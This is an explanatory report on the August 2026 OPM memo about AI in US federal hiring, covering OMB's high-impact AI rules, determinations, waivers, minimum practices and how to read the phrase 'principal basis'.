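# The August 2026 OPM memo on the use of AI in US federal hiring

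## How federal hiring works and why OPM issued the memo

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's central human resources agency. On 27 August 2026, its director, Scott Kupor, told the heads of federal agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not "high-impact". White House policy applies that label to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people, such as whether someone gets a job. Agencies must test a high-impact tool before they deploy it, assess its likely impact and monitor it for harm afterwards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Kupor's conclusion depends mainly on an official independently reviewing the material behind the AI's output and basing the decision on that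 review. If officials simply approve the AI's output, the use counts as high-impact.

### From vacancy to job offer

The federal government hires for roughly 150,000 jobs a year, according to Kupor's post on OPM's blog, *Hiring is hard* (2026). Many of these jobs are in the competitive service, the part of the civil service that people enter through open competition. OPM signs agreements that let agencies examine outside candidates themselves, which the Department of the Interior's hiring policy calls delegated examining authority. Within an agency, the hiring manager has the vacancy and chooses the new employee. HR specialists run the hiring procedure and largely determine which candidates the manager sees.

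When a bureau needs an accountant, the manager first writes a position description, which sets out the job's main duties, its responsibilities and its place in the chain of supervision. A classifier, an HR specialist in job categories, then matches the description to one of 609 federal classification standards and assigns a title, an occupational series (0510 for accountants) and one of more than 150 pay levels. Kupor considers writing position descriptions one of the most persistent bottlenecks in federal hiring.

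An agency needs a job analysis, a study of the knowledge, skills and abilities that the work demands. OPM's *GS Quals Operating Manual* requires one for each hiring action, under the regulation 5 CFR 300.103, and the qualifications in the job posting have to come from that analysis. The agency also uses the analysis to develop the crediting plan, its scoring guide for rating applicants to that job. At the Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams and water projects in the western states, HR staff and the hiring official plan all this together before recruitment begins, including which subject matter experts will sit on the assessment panels.

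HR then posts the announcement on USAJOBS, the government's job site. Applicants attach a résumé there, continue to the agency's own application system and may have to fill in a questionnaire about their past experience (USAJOBS, *How does the application process work?*). The agency starts its review after the announcement closes.

HR specialists first check each application for eligibility and for minimum qualifications, the education or experience that a person must have before the agency can consider them. Applicants who fall short go no further, and the hiring manager may never see their names. For 90% of competitive announcements open to the public, agencies relied solely on this HR review of the résumé and the applicant's answers to a self-assessment questionnaire, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024). If an applicant wrongly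 claimed to be an expert and the specialist misread the résumé, no further test would have caught the mistake. OPM wants agencies to rely less on applicants' own claims. Its *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* set targets for agencies to use competency-based assessments for 75% of positions in fiscal 2026 and 100% in fiscal 2027, up from about 20% in fiscal 2024.

Next, HR rates the qualified applicants against the crediting plan and puts them in order. OPM's *Rule of Many FAQs* compare two ways to do this. In category rating, HR sorts applicants into predefined groups, such as Best Qualified and Qualified. Under the "Rule of Many", each applicant gets a numerical score and HR ranks them by score. The Rule of Many replaced the Rule of Three, under which managers chose among the three top-ranked candidates, as OPM's Veronica Hinton explained in *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring through Candidate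 Ranking*. The final rule from OPM (2025) took effect on 7 November 2025, and agencies had until 9 March 2026 to comply in full. Exact scores matter more under the Rule of Many than in category rating, since a point or two can move someone up or down the list.

Under veterans' preference, honorably discharged veterans get extra points or, in category rating, are placed above the non-veterans in their group. According to OPM, a manager who wants to pass over a higher-ranked veteran has to ask the agency's HR office or OPM for an exception. A specialist who misreads a veteran's discharge papers can therefore change the order of the list.

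That list is the certificate of eligibles, and an HR specialist issues it to the hiring manager. In one OPM training exercise, the certificate lists 12 candidates, all from the highest quality category. The manager reads their applications, interviews some of them, checks references and picks someone. Once an announcement has closed, an older timetable, the *45-Day Model*, gives HR 15 working days to screen, rate and rank applicants, the selecting official 27 to read applications, interview and choose, and HR another 3 to make the offer. A footnote to it already mentions that an automated assessment system might shorten the first screening step.

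Between selection and the final offer, HR can review the case file for missing documents and procedural errors. The agency first makes a tentative offer. If the candidate accepts, the agency starts a background investigation, and it makes the offer final when the investigation and any extra security checks are complete. A chart from the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, a Treasury bureau whose service center handles hiring for managers, allows 3 days for the tentative offer, 10 for the checks, 2 for the official offer and 14 until the first day at work.

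### Two rulebooks

An agency that uses AI in this process has to follow rules from both OPM and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House. OPM sets federal hiring policy, including how to classify jobs, assess applicants, and apply veterans' preference. It also supplies much of the software, including USAJOBS and USA Staffing, the platform many HR offices use for hiring. OMB sets the rules for how agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, created the current version of the high-impact category, and each agency's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer (CAIO) receives the paperwork under it.

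OPM is the authority on what a minimum-qualifications review is, and OMB is the authority on whether an AI tool that helps with one is high-impact. Kupor's memo gives OPM's opinion on the second question.

### Why OPM stepped in

OPM's stated reason for the memo is to speed up hiring. An executive order that President Trump signed on 20 January 2025 called for changes to federal hiring, and on 29 May 2025 the White House Domestic Policy Council and OPM issued the Merit Hiring Plan in response. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* lists the plan's main changes as new recruitment methods, skills-based hiring, a revised application process and a shorter time to hire. The target for average time to hire is 80 days. Kupor argues that agencies may be giving up both efficiency and quality by not using AI to help meet that target.

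OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, made the case at more length in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a blog post that accompanied the memo. He writes that the average federal hire takes 87 days, and he treats that number as proof that the current process does not work.

The average time to hire was 101.2 days in fiscal 2023, a day longer than the year before and four days longer than in 2021, according to FedManager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*. In fiscal 2024, the baseline year for OPM's target, it was 101 days. If Starr counts the same way, agencies had already cut 14 of the 21 days needed to reach the target before Kupor sent his memo.

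Starr does not say when his 87 days start and end, and OPM has measured hiring time in more than one way. In OPM's *Time to Hire Overview* (2023), the count runs from the day the manager validates the need for a hire to the new employee's first day. OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* include that average and a shorter one that stops when the candidate accepts the tentative offer. Starr probably means the longer count. The Federation of American Scientists split the 101-day average into 55 days up to acceptance of an offer and 46 from then to the start date, and it would be odd for the first part to have grown from 55 days to 87 while OPM was pushing agencies to hire faster.

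That split also limits how much AI can help meet the target. Background investigations and security checks come after the tentative offer, and tools that draft position descriptions or read résumés do not shorten them. Nearly all the time such tools could save is in the first 55 days, part of which managers spend arranging interviews.

Starr's other explanation is that HR employees have little incentive to try AI. An employee who tries it risks being accused of misusing it, while the benefits of a faster hire go to other people in the agency. Without a clear policy, he writes, many people do nothing. This hurts applicants who wait or take another job, managers with an empty seat, and taxpayers. When OPM staff asked agencies what was holding them back, they found that agencies were "overly cautious" about OMB's standard and often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact.

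This is a believable account of how a large bureaucracy behaves, but the evidence for it is conversations. Starr names no agency that held back, counts no stalled projects, and offers no data for his claim that AI alongside human judgement leads to better outcomes. The agencies also had some reason to be cautious, because OMB's list of uses that it presumes to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening and hiring.

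The memo only partly fixes the incentive problem that Starr describes. Each agency still has to assess its own workflow, one of its officials still has to put the conclusion in writing for the CAIO, and the agency is still responsible if that conclusion is wrong. But the official can now cite a published OPM view and use model wording in the paperwork, which may be enough to reassure a nervous HR office.

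### The AI that agencies already had

Before the memo, on 4 May 2026, Kupor had already announced USA Class, an AI tool for writing position descriptions. OPM trained its model on thousands of descriptions that federal managers had written. A manager answers plain-language prompts about the job's duties and required skills, and the tool produces a draft. The manager can edit the draft or ask for changes, and the classifier then uses the tool to add the classification requirements. OPM made it available at no extra cost to every agency that uses USA Staffing, and the rollout was to begin in early May.

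Kupor wrote in his blog post that every position description the tool generates is accurate, compliant and ready to use. OPM's guidance for users in *What is USA Class?* is more careful. Under it, the tool only helps with drafting and does not classify a position or determine its final series, title or grade. Managers must verify the duties it drafts, and classifiers remain responsible for the factor content, the part of the description that supports the job's grade.

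Only the careful version fits the August memo. Kupor's view that AI drafting is usually not high-impact depends on an official reviewing the draft, revising it and adopting it as their own. If a manager believed the blog post and adopted a "ready to use" description without a substantive, documented review, the drafting would count as a high-impact use under Kupor's analysis.

Some agencies have their own tools. An official at the General Services Administration, which handles government property and purchasing, recently said that AI helps its HR staff and managers develop job classifications quickly, according to Government Executive's *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI*. This use sounds closer to the classification work that OPM excludes from USA Class.

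OPM plans to introduce more AI tools. Kupor wants to use AI throughout a federal career, including in customer service for people applying for retirement benefits, FedScoop reported. For hiring, Starr promises new features in USAJOBS, USA Staffing and USA Hire, and names better search and plain-language job titles and descriptions. Kupor says USA Class and USA Performance will also get AI features, and he tells agencies not to wait for any of these updates. None of the features Starr names would screen or score applicants. An agency that wants AI for those steps now would probably have to buy or build it, though OPM offers help on request through its Artificial Intelligence Governance and Adoption Program.

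### What legal force the memo has

Kupor issued the memo as OPM's director. OPM staff developed the memo's assessments in consultation with OMB, but Kupor states that they are OPM's views, not official OMB determinations. If the memo conflicts with OMB's memo M-25-21, M-25-21 prevails. The OPM memo adds no requirement stricter than OMB's and changes none of OMB's rules. It creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a rejected applicant could not sue an agency merely for ignoring the memo's conditions.

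The memo is therefore advice to agencies from a well-placed source. OMB could still disagree with OPM about a particular tool, although an open clash is less likely because OMB helped draft the memo. OPM also has some leverage because it oversees the agencies that hire under delegated authority, and Kupor says this oversight will now include AI-assisted steps.

Kupor names four categories that OPM considers generally not high-impact:

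- AI may draft the materials for a job opening, such as position descriptions, crediting plans and interview questions, if the drafting itself does not affect anyone's access to employment and the agency reviews, validates and adopts the text before using it.
- Support for decisions about individual applicants includes résumé screening, eligibility checks and candidate summaries, provided that the AI output is not a principal basis for the decision.
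- In quality control before an offer, the AI has to stick to administrative completeness and errors in the case file, and its output cannot be a principal basis for approving, delaying or rejecting the selection or the final offer.
- Analysis of the hiring program as a whole, for example of time-to-hire or applicant flow across completed hires, qualifies where no individual employment decision turns on the result.

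The second category drew the sharpest outside criticism, because those summaries and screens can strongly affect who gets hired. None of the four categories mentions rating and scoring candidates, which could matter even more. In an appendix table, Kupor concludes that this use is also typically not high-impact, as long as an official can trace each score to the crediting plan and the applicant's own answers.

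## High-impact AI: which government uses carry extra duties

The full definition of high-impact AI is in M-25-21, which OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued on 3 April 2025 as *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" and those decisions have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of six interests:

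- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- the ability to get essential government services or resources
- people's health and safety
- public safety or critical infrastructure
- strategic assets, such as high-value property and classified information

AI used in hiring can be high-impact mainly because it affects access to employment. Applicants lose access to a job if HR screens them out or their score is too low to reach the manager's list. A tool that treated men and women differently would also affect civil rights. Any step that decides which applicants go forward therefore has a serious enough effect to qualify, but people can still dispute whether the AI's output was a principal basis for the decision.

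Vought does not define "principal basis". He says that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. A footnote adds that AI can be part of a process in a sensitive area without being high-impact, as long as its output is not a principal basis for the decision. Kupor interprets the term by asking what in fact supplies the justification for a decision.

The definition leaves out some AI that could still do harm. Vought's description of the risks of government AI includes AI that "merely informs" a decision and AI that "silently declines to take an action". A résumé search that never brings up a qualified accountant would be an example of the second. OMB recognizes these risks but requires the safeguards only for AI that is a principal basis for a decision.

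M-25-21 does not count hiring software as AI if it only follows rules written by people. An agency therefore has no duties under M-25-21 for a program that adds up questionnaire answers by a fixed formula, even if the total decides which applicants reach the manager. A machine-learning model that does the same job counts as AI, however simple it is. If an agency adds an AI summary feature to a larger hiring platform, the rules apply to that feature and not to the whole platform.

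### Uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact

Vought lists 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, among them medical diagnosis, crime forecasts, robots that could injure people and risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country. The entry on jobs begins "Determination of the terms or conditions of Federal employment, including pre-employment screening". It also lists hiring, firing, pay, promotion, discipline and reasonable accommodation for disabilities, among other things.

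Most AI that judges applicants belongs in that entry. Kupor says that résumé screening, scoring and recommendations about applicants fall under it, and that drafting job materials, checking case files and analyzing past hires "may" do so. A tool outside the 15 listed categories is still high-impact if it meets the definition, so agencies must check the definition as well as the list.

M-25-21 is unclear about when the presumption begins. The sentence that introduces the list limits it to AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action". Taken literally, this would let an agency decide that its résumé screener was not a principal basis, and so not subject to the presumption, without documenting that decision. But elsewhere Vought writes that OMB automatically presumes uses in the listed categories to be high-impact, and that an official who concludes otherwise must document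 it. This broader reading makes more sense, because under the literal one an agency would have to decide whether its AI was a principal basis before it knew whether it had to document the decision. Kupor also takes the broader view, telling agencies to treat a listed use as high-impact unless they determine that it is not.

An agency that wants an AI résumé screener would therefore go through these steps:

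1. It checks whether the use belongs to a listed category. Résumé screening does, so the presumption applies.
2. An official compares the tool's output and risks with the definition.
3. If the use does not meet the definition, the official documents that determination and notifies the CAIO. The agency can then use the tool without the minimum practices.
4. If the use does meet the definition, the agency carries out all seven minimum practices, unless the CAIO waives one or more of them.

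### Determinations and waivers

Kupor tells agencies to put determinations and waivers in separate documents. A determination is a finding that the extra duties do not apply to a use, while a waiver excuses the agency from some of the duties that do apply.

| | Determination | Waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | The output is not a principal basis, or the decision has no serious effect on a listed interest | The practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would be an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations |
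| Who signs | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the CAIO | The CAIO, who cannot delegate the decision |
| What it needs | Written documentation | A written finding, with a risk assessment specific to the system and its context |
| Later review | The CAIO can reopen it at any time | The CAIO certifies it every year and can revoke it at any time |
| Report to OMB | On request | Within 30 days |

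A determination is much easier to get. M-25-21 does not specify how senior the official must be or what the documentation must contain, and it does not require the CAIO to agree before the agency starts using the tool. It also does not prevent the office that wants the tool from making the determination itself. Vought encourages agencies to give responsibility for AI risks to the officials accountable for the results, which in hiring probably means someone in HR.

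Kupor asks for somewhat more. He says an agency can overcome the presumption only with a "documented factual basis". His model form, which agencies don't have to use, has the official describe the actual workflow. It also commits the agency to look again if the tool changes or an audit shows that the human review is not working as described.

OMB may not learn of a determination for some time. The main text of M-25-21 requires CAIOs to provide determinations on request, as the table above shows, but a list of deadlines at the end requires agencies to report them directly to OMB, along with waivers. An agency could reasonably follow either instruction.

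A waiver requires a stronger argument. Suppose an agency wants to skip the appeals process for its résumé screener because rereading rejected applications would slow hiring. The CAIO would have to find that the rereading was an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. Missing the 80-day hiring target for a few accountants probably would not qualify. A government hospital short of nurses might have a better case. Nobody outside the agency has to approve the waiver, although OMB gets the justification and evidence afterwards.

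Agencies have set up their own procedures for waivers. The General Services Administration sends waiver requests to both its chief AI officer and a board of senior leaders, according to *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), a Federation of American Scientists review of the rules. The Department of Labor said it did not expect to grant any waivers.

The Department of Homeland Security has gone furthest in the other direction. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's revised AI directive lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including outright prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. This matters less for a hiring tool than it might seem, because the directive says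 waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21 still limits waivers of the minimum practices. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that such wording will restrain a chief AI officer who wants to grant a waiver.

Each agency must also publish a summary of every determination and waiver with the reasons for it, as far as law and government-wide policy allow, or state that it has none. These summaries are the first place to look for why an agency considers its résumé screener exempt.

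### The seven minimum practices

Suppose an agency buys a tool that screens résumés for accountant jobs and flags applicants it rates as unqualified, and HR specialists usually act on the flags without checking the résumés themselves. That use is high-impact, so the agency must meet extra requirements before turning the tool on.

The extra duties start with pre-deployment testing. M-25-21 calls for tests that reflect real use, along with a plan for reducing the risks and a statement of the expected benefits. A sensible test of a résumé-screening tool would have experienced specialists reread résumés from closed accountant vacancies, then count how many qualified people the tool would have rejected. If the vendor won't share the model or its data, the agency has to test the tool from outside, for example by submitting résumés and looking at the results. M-25-21 sets no sample size or maximum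 error rate, so the agency decides what counts as a pass.

The agency must also complete an AI impact assessment, which is the longest piece of paperwork. It covers:

- the tool's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the way HR does the job now
- the quality of the data behind the tool, including any information about race, sex, age or other protected characteristics
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and what the agency plans to do about them
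- costs, expected savings and a schedule for reassessment

For the résumé tool, the assessment might compare the hours the tool saves with the number of mistakes it makes, and describe what the agency will do if the tool rejects older applicants more often. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool then reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. M-25-21 calls this step "independent review", but it is a review of the tool, while Kupor's argument depends on an official's independent review of each applicant's record.

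Once the tool is in use, the agency has to monitor it, with repeat tests and periodic human review where feasible. HR could recheck a random sample of rejected résumés every month, and should do so again when the vendor updates the model or the agency starts using the tool for a different occupation.

People who use the tool need periodic training in that specific tool. HR specialists would have to learn what a flag means, what kinds of résumés the tool misreads and how to find the passage that led to a flag.

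Vought also requires human oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable. The agency might make one specialist answerable for each rejection and give HR the power to turn the tool off. As a fail-safe, it could send any résumé the software can't read to a person instead of rejecting it.

Rejected applicants must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. The agency can adapt an existing process for this. If the tool wrongly flags an accountant, a "timely" review ought to happen before the manager picks someone else, because a later correction is unlikely to get the accountant the job.

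The last practice is feedback. Where appropriate, the agency must give users and the public a way to comment on the tool, and must consider their comments. For example, HR specialists could report bad flags, and applicants could fill in a short survey after applying.

The qualifiers give agencies a lot of discretion. M-25-21 requires monitoring "where feasible" and appeals "when appropriate", and lets each agency decide when that is. The duties to test the tool, assess its impact and train its users have no such qualifiers. Agencies can also streamline approvals for closely related uses, so they might be able to reuse much of the same work for accountants and auditors.

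A careful buyer would want to know most of this anyway before letting software reject job applicants. The extra work is writing it down, finding a reviewer who was not involved, and keeping the documents current. A determination spares the agency that work but also removes the requirement to find out how often the tool is wrong.

### Pilots and the April 2026 deadline

An agency can pilot a high-impact tool without the full set of practices. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's Chief AI Officer must certify and centrally track it. When possible, people who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out, with enough notice to decide. The agency still applies the minimum practices where practicable.

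Vought does not say how small or short a pilot must be. A six-month trial on open vacancies could cause some applicants to miss out on a job, and many of them might have had no practical way to opt out. An agency could avoid this by running the tool on vacancies it has already filled. No hiring decision would then depend on the output, so the trial would not be high-impact.

For everything else, agencies had 365 days from the date of M-25-21 to document that they had put the practices in place. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* gives the deadline as 15 April 2026, but the 365 days ended on 3 April. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI functionality, but HR could keep using its hiring platform without the flags.

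The deadline had passed almost five months before Kupor sent his memo, so an agency that now adopts a high-impact hiring tool gets no grace period. This also makes it risky to determine on weak grounds that a tool is not high-impact. If the CAIO later reverses that determination, HR may have to switch the tool off in the middle of a hiring round while it does the testing it skipped.

### What changed from the 2024 rules

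M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which Shalanda Young, OMB's director in the Biden administration, issued as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* in March 2024. M-24-10 had two categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting", and hiring tools belonged to the second. The definition of "rights-impacting" already covered employment and applied only when the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision. Brookings sees continuity between the two memoranda, and it is right about the basic test.

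The presumption differs between the 2024 and 2025 wordings. In 2024, Young applied it to AI that agencies used "to control or significantly influence the outcomes" of listed activities, including pre-employment screening and hiring. A tool can meet that test more easily than the 2025 test of being a principal basis for a decision. For example, an AI summary that a manager reads before choosing whom to interview could sway the choice even if the manager also read every application. Under the 2024 wording, the summary would probably have been presumed rights-impacting. Under the literal 2025 wording, the presumption covers it only if it is a principal basis for the choice.

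In 2024, an agency could still take such a tool out of the category if it didn't meet the definition, but only the CAIO could make that finding. The finding required a documented risk assessment of the specific system, and the CAIO had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Today an official of unspecified rank can exempt a tool with a written explanation. Kupor could have read "principal basis" the same way under the old rules, but each agency's CAIO would then have had to sign off on every presumed tool and tell OMB why. For hiring tools, the new wording mostly changes who has to justify an exemption and how much work that takes, with much less effect on which tools qualify.

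The 2025 definition is wider in one respect. Young's definition covered only decisions "concerning a specific individual or entity", and Vought dropped that phrase. A crediting plan applies to all applicants for a job, not to a particular person, so AI that drafts one probably fell outside the old definition but can fall inside the new one. Kupor seems to accept this, since he would treat an AI-drafted crediting plan as high-impact if the agency did not validate it before use.

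Under M-24-10, an agency with a rights-impacting hiring tool had to check whether the tool performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, notify people when the AI led to a decision against them, and let them opt out in favor of a human where practicable. M-25-21 contains none of these requirements, although an agency's impact assessment must still address possible discrimination. Langevin describes the change as a move from preventing discrimination to offering remedies afterwards. The lack of notice also weakens the remedy, because an applicant who doesn't know that software flagged their résumé has little reason to ask for a human to look at it.

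Young had also told agencies to train staff against automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Vought kept the training requirement but dropped the mention of automation bias. The omission is odd because so much now depends on HR specialists reviewing AI output properly.

Langevin notes that the pilot exemption is new and argues that the 2025 waiver standard is broader and more permissive. The texts do not support her claim about waivers, because both give the same two grounds, word for word.

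### Whether OMB has changed the rules since

On 29 September 2026, a month after the OPM memo, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, so a résumé screener that an agency relabels "SI" is still AI under M-25-21.

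OMB does not appear to have amended M-25-21. The White House list of OMB memoranda still included it in July 2026 and showed no replacement. In October, Wilkinson still treated it as current policy when she compared Homeland Security's new directive with it. The change of name was also incomplete in December, when some agencies were still saying "AI", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

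## Principal basis: when an AI output counts as the ground of a decision

Whether an agency has to test its résumé screener usually depends on the phrase "a principal basis", which Vought left undefined in M-25-21. Kupor had to give it a meaning before he could tell agencies which hiring tools escape the minimum practices. His argument has four steps:

1. A use of AI is high-impact only if the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision with serious effects.
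2. A principal basis for a decision is whatever in fact supplies its justification.
3. When an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, that review supplies the justification.
4. So the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision, and the use is generally not high-impact.

Starr uses a minimum-qualifications review as a simple example. He writes that the job requirements and the résumé determine the outcome, and that AI highlighting the relevant lines merely supports the decision, provided the official considers the whole package. Suppose an accountant job requires 24 credit hours in accounting and the tool highlights 15 on an applicant's transcript. An HR specialist reads the transcript, counts 15 and rejects the applicant. The specialist can justify the rejection by citing the transcript and the rule, without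 mentioning the tool.

### Why human oversight is not enough

Kupor writes that human oversight does not exempt a use of AI "by itself". In his account, the use is exempt because the official's review gives the decision its own justification. He had little room to argue otherwise, because Vought says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

A specialist might approve 60 AI rejections in one morning by clicking a button for each. A person has then overseen every decision, but the only reason for each rejection is that the tool flagged the applicant. Kupor says agencies must treat this kind of use as high-impact.

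He calls his test "functional, not formal", meaning that it depends on where the justification for the decision actually comes from, not on whether the workflow includes a human approval step. For recommendations against an applicant, he considers it a warning sign if the official's recorded reasons merely restate the AI's and the official has not verified them against the application.

The first step of the argument only repeats OMB's definition, so there is little to dispute in it. The other steps are OPM's own.

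### Justification or influence

Kupor treats a decision's basis as its justification, but "basis" could also mean whatever caused the decision. On this causal reading, an AI output is a basis for hiring decisions if it changes who gets the job, no matter what reasons the official writes down. It is a principal basis if its influence is large.

Kupor's reading fits how lawyers usually talk about government decisions. Since *SEC v. Chenery* in 1943, US courts have judged an agency's decision by the grounds the agency gave at the time. The reading is also easier to apply, because an agency can look for reasons in a case file but needs something like an experiment to find out what an official would have done without the tool.

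The causal reading may also cover too much. Sorting applications by surname instead of by date probably changes who gets an interview occasionally, because people read the fiftieth résumé less carefully than the first, but people wouldn't call alphabetical order a basis for hiring. The word "principal" excludes small influences like this, but M-25-21 doesn't indicate how large an influence would have to be to count.

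The causal reading is closer to the purpose of the safeguards. An agency tests a screener to find out how many qualified people it would wrongly reject. Those people lose the same chance whether the file contains the tool's reasons or an official's. Officials can also be honestly mistaken about what persuaded them. Someone who sees "lacks supervisory experience" at the top of a summary and then opens the résumé may believe they reached that conclusion on their own.

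Kupor also relies on more than justification. One of his conditions for résumé screening is that the official "would reach the same result on review of the source documents themselves", which concerns whether the AI changed the result.

Taken literally, this condition is hard to reconcile with Starr's claim that AI alongside human judgment leads to better outcomes. If a tool helps a specialist notice a qualifying job near the bottom of a résumé, it improves the decision by changing the result, but the use fails the condition because the specialist would not have reached that result alone. Kupor probably means, more loosely, that a careful reader of the documents would agree with the decision. A tool could then correct an official's mistakes and still meet the condition, but the test would again be whether the documents justify the decision.

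On either interpretation, an agency could check the condition in much the same way. It would give a sample of applications to specialists who had not seen the AI's output, and compare their decisions with the originals. It would also need to know how often two specialists disagree when neither uses AI, because the tool would not be the cause of some of the differences.

### Three cases

Suppose an applicant for the accountant job has no accounting credits. The tool flags her as unqualified, and the specialist rejects her without opening the transcript. Any competent specialist would have rejected her anyway, so a simple causal test would not count the tool's output as a basis for the decision. Kupor's test does count it, because the flag is the only reason the specialist had. His test works better here, since a specialist who never opens the transcript will treat the next applicant the same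 way, and that flag may be wrong.

*A summary that omits a relevant job.* Another applicant's only relevant experience is two years of bookkeeping at a family firm, which he lists near the end of his résumé. The AI summary leaves it out. The specialist checks every passage the summary cites, finds no errors, and concludes that the applicant lacks the required experience. On the causal reading, the summary is clearly a basis for the rejection.

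Under Kupor's test, the answer depends on what else the specialist read. He expects officials to review the "entirety of the package", so checking only the cited passages is not enough. But suppose the specialist went through the whole résumé and skimmed past the family firm because the summary had led her to expect nothing there. She reviewed the record, and the reasons she wrote down are her own. Kupor's test would seem to treat this use as not high-impact, although the applicant lost his chance because of the tool's omission.

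This is the hardest case for OPM because citations are much less help with experience that a tool has missed than with experience it has invented. A specialist can catch invented experience by looking for the cited passage and not finding it. Kupor partly addresses the problem by requiring agencies to establish the tool's accuracy through sampling and quality assurance, with particular attention to decisions that remove an applicant. Sampling would reveal that the tool had missed the family firm only if the person checking read the résumé without relying on the summary.

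Two specialists reject similar applicants, and their files look the same. Each file contains an AI summary with citations, a paragraph of reasons that refers to the transcript, and a signature. One specialist read the application and wrote the paragraph herself, while the other reworded the AI's rationale and never opened the transcript.

In Kupor's view, the first specialist's review supplied the justification, while the second specialist merely ratified the output. Yet he also says that what matters is whether the "documented record" shows the official's independent judgment, and the two specialists' records are the same. The sensible way to reconcile these statements is to treat the record as evidence of the review. A good record then makes it more likely that the review happened, but an agency can still find out that it did not.

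To tell the two specialists apart, an agency would need evidence from outside the file. Its software could log whether each specialist opened the transcript and for how long. The agency could also put a few wrong summaries into a training exercise and see who notices. Kupor's model form mentions testing and audits, but he does not say what an audit of the human review should look for.

The test is also hard to apply to a whole workflow, because agencies classify a use of AI, which can cover thousands of decisions by dozens of people. Kupor writes about what officials do "in practice" but sets no proportion, so it is unclear whether a use is high-impact if nine specialists read every application and a tenth does not. An agency also normally makes its determination before it has seen anyone use the tool, so it has to predict how its staff will behave. Kupor accepts that the prediction may be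 wrong, since his model form includes a promise to revisit the determination after a bad audit.

### AI interviews for the Tech Force

A real program raises some of the same questions. In September 2026, the government was about to use AI to interview some job applicants, according to CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say*. The first trial was for the Tech Force, which recruits technologists from the private sector for two-year government posts. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US government to use AI virtual agents as part of interviewing, hiring*, the company CodeSignal would supply tools to screen applications in the early rounds, its virtual agents would interview applicants by phone, audio or text, and hiring managers would receive transcripts.

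A manager who reads a transcript sees the applicant's own answers and can judge them directly. On Kupor's reading, that judgment could be the justification for the decision. The AI still has some influence because its questions affect what the applicant gets to say. If it never asks about the applicant's best project, the project may not be in the transcript, and the manager will not know that it is missing.

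The early screening is harder to exempt, because if the software rejects an applicant before any official reads the application, its output is clearly a principal basis for the decision on both readings. The government could temporarily avoid the full set of minimum practices by running the trial as a certified pilot, but that would be a separate exemption with its own conditions.

### Why the word "a" matters

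Even if the official's review supplies a justification, the AI's output can still be a principal basis for the decision. Vought wrote "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. For example, if a manager chooses an accountant because of a strong work sample and an excellent interview, both are principal bases for the choice.

This is easy to overlook. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, wrote in its summary of the memo that AI can extract and summarize information without serving as "the principal basis" for a decision. An agency could pass that test much more easily, since the AI output would only have to matter less than one other factor.

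Kupor uses the right wording, but to reach his conclusion he also has to show that the official's justification leaves no major role for the AI's output. His own conditions make this harder. He describes the official as relying on the whole package, "including (but not limited to)" the AI's summary, so the summary is one basis for the decision. The remaining question is whether it is important enough to be a principal basis.

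OPM has a good answer for purely factual summaries. Such a summary only repeats evidence already in the application, so an official could delete it and the justification would still be complete. The same is true of Starr's highlighted lines.

The answer is weaker for a recommendation or a score, because these add a judgment that is not in the applicant's documents. If a specialist considers an application borderline and rejects it partly because the tool rated it 62 out of 100, deleting the score leaves a gap in the reasoning. The specialist's own view and the score could then both be principal bases. Kupor addresses this by requiring that the reasons trace to evidence in the application, so the specialist would have to explain the decision without relying on the score. But in many borderline cases the specialist could reasonably justify either result, and the score may determine which justification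 the specialist writes.

By "independently", Kupor evidently means that the official is free to disagree with the AI and has read enough to do so. The word could also mean that the official forms a view before seeing the AI's output, but Kupor has the official consider the summary along with everything else and then "adopt" the AI-assisted work. His standard is reasonable for a supervisor checking a colleague's draft. The memo's wording cannot settle whether it works as well with software that produces hundreds of confidently worded summaries a day, because that depends on how people behave when they review AI output.

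The "decisional logic" of some tools is also difficult to evaluate. An official can check whether a formula adds up the points correctly, but a language model may produce a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached its recommendation. The official can still test the stated reasons against the résumé, and that may be enough to justify one decision. However, this check will not reveal a bias toward graduates of certain universities, because each explanation may look fine.

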